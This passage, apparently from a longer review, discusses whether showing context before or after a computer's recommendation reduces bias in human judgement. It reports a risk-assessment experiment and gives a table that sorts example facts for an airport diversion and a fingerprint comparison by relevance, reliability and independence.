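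The method is harder to apply when the facts do not arrive in clearly separated pieces. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is still unclear how investigators could use the method there. For facial recognition, Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the computer's scores until the user has recorded a decision, then documenting any revision. They acknowledge that this would not necessarily prevent bias, but it would make the scores' influence visible.

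*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested whether the order of information protects a final judgement from bias by irrelevant facts. In this preregistered experiment, 308 mostly inexperienced participants used a standard scale to assess a fictitious sex offender's risk of reoffending, then decided how closely to follow its result. The scale put his risk below average. One group saw only the facts the scale needed. A second also saw irrelevant facts from the start, and a third saw them only after learning the scale's result.

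The irrelevant facts led people to depart further from the scale, and delaying them did not help. The data were about 23 times more likely if the irrelevant facts had an effect than if they had none, and about six times more likely if delaying them made no difference than if it helped. If the scale counts as a simple recommender, the study directly compares showing context before and after a recommendation, though only for irrelevant context.

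The third group completed the scale but read the irrelevant facts before recording how far they would follow it, so sequencing could not have fully protected their final judgement. In stricter versions of the method, people record a judgement before they see any biasing information. Oberlader and Verschuere still describe the expanded method as promising in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, a reply to a commentary on their experiment.

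### Relevant, reliable and independent context

"Context" means different things in research on recommenders, which favors showing it early, and in research on forensic bias, which favors withholding it. In the Mars task it meant the weather over the landing site, which is part of the evidence for the decision. In forensic studies it usually means a confession or a criminal record, which is not part of the evidence the examiner has to assess. In both fields, the person should study the primary evidence before seeing a proposed answer.

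A fact belongs before the recommendation if it meets three conditions.

- **Relevant:** it bears on the particular question this person has to answer.
- **Reliable:** it is accurate and current. In the icing experiment, pilots with a wrong status display did worse than pilots with no display.
- **Independent:** it would have been the same whatever the recommender had answered. A storm map can pass even if the computer used it too, because the computer's verdict does not alter the map. The computer's own summary of the weather is more doubtful, since it may contain the same mistake as the verdict.

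The table applies these conditions to the closure of Hamburg airport in the pilot study, where the system recommended Hanover, and to a fingerprint comparison.

| Fact | Relevant? | Reliable? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can this aircraft land at Hanover?** | | | |
| Other flights are diverting there | Yes | If the traffic report is current | Yes: the system ignored traffic |
| A red warning about a wet runway elsewhere | Slightly | The runway report is, but the colour exaggerates it | No: the system chose what to highlight |
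| **Did the same finger leave both prints?** | | | |
| The surface that held the print was curved | Yes: it may have distorted the print | If someone recorded it at the scene | Yes |
| The suspect confessed | No | Not always | Not if police questioned the suspect because of the match |
| The computer ranked this candidate first | Only as the computer's opinion | Depends on the search | No: it is the answer under review |

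For the Hamburg diversion, the pilots should see the traffic before the recommendation, because they were not under time pressure in that emergency. If a passenger is having a heart attack, even a fact that meets all three conditions may not be worth the delay unless it could change the choice of airport.

The fingerprint examiner should know from the start that the print was left on a curved surface, and should record the print's features before seeing the candidates, which should be shuffled and shown without scores. The confession should go to the detective, who must decide who committed the crime and can weigh it once, alongside the examiner's finding.
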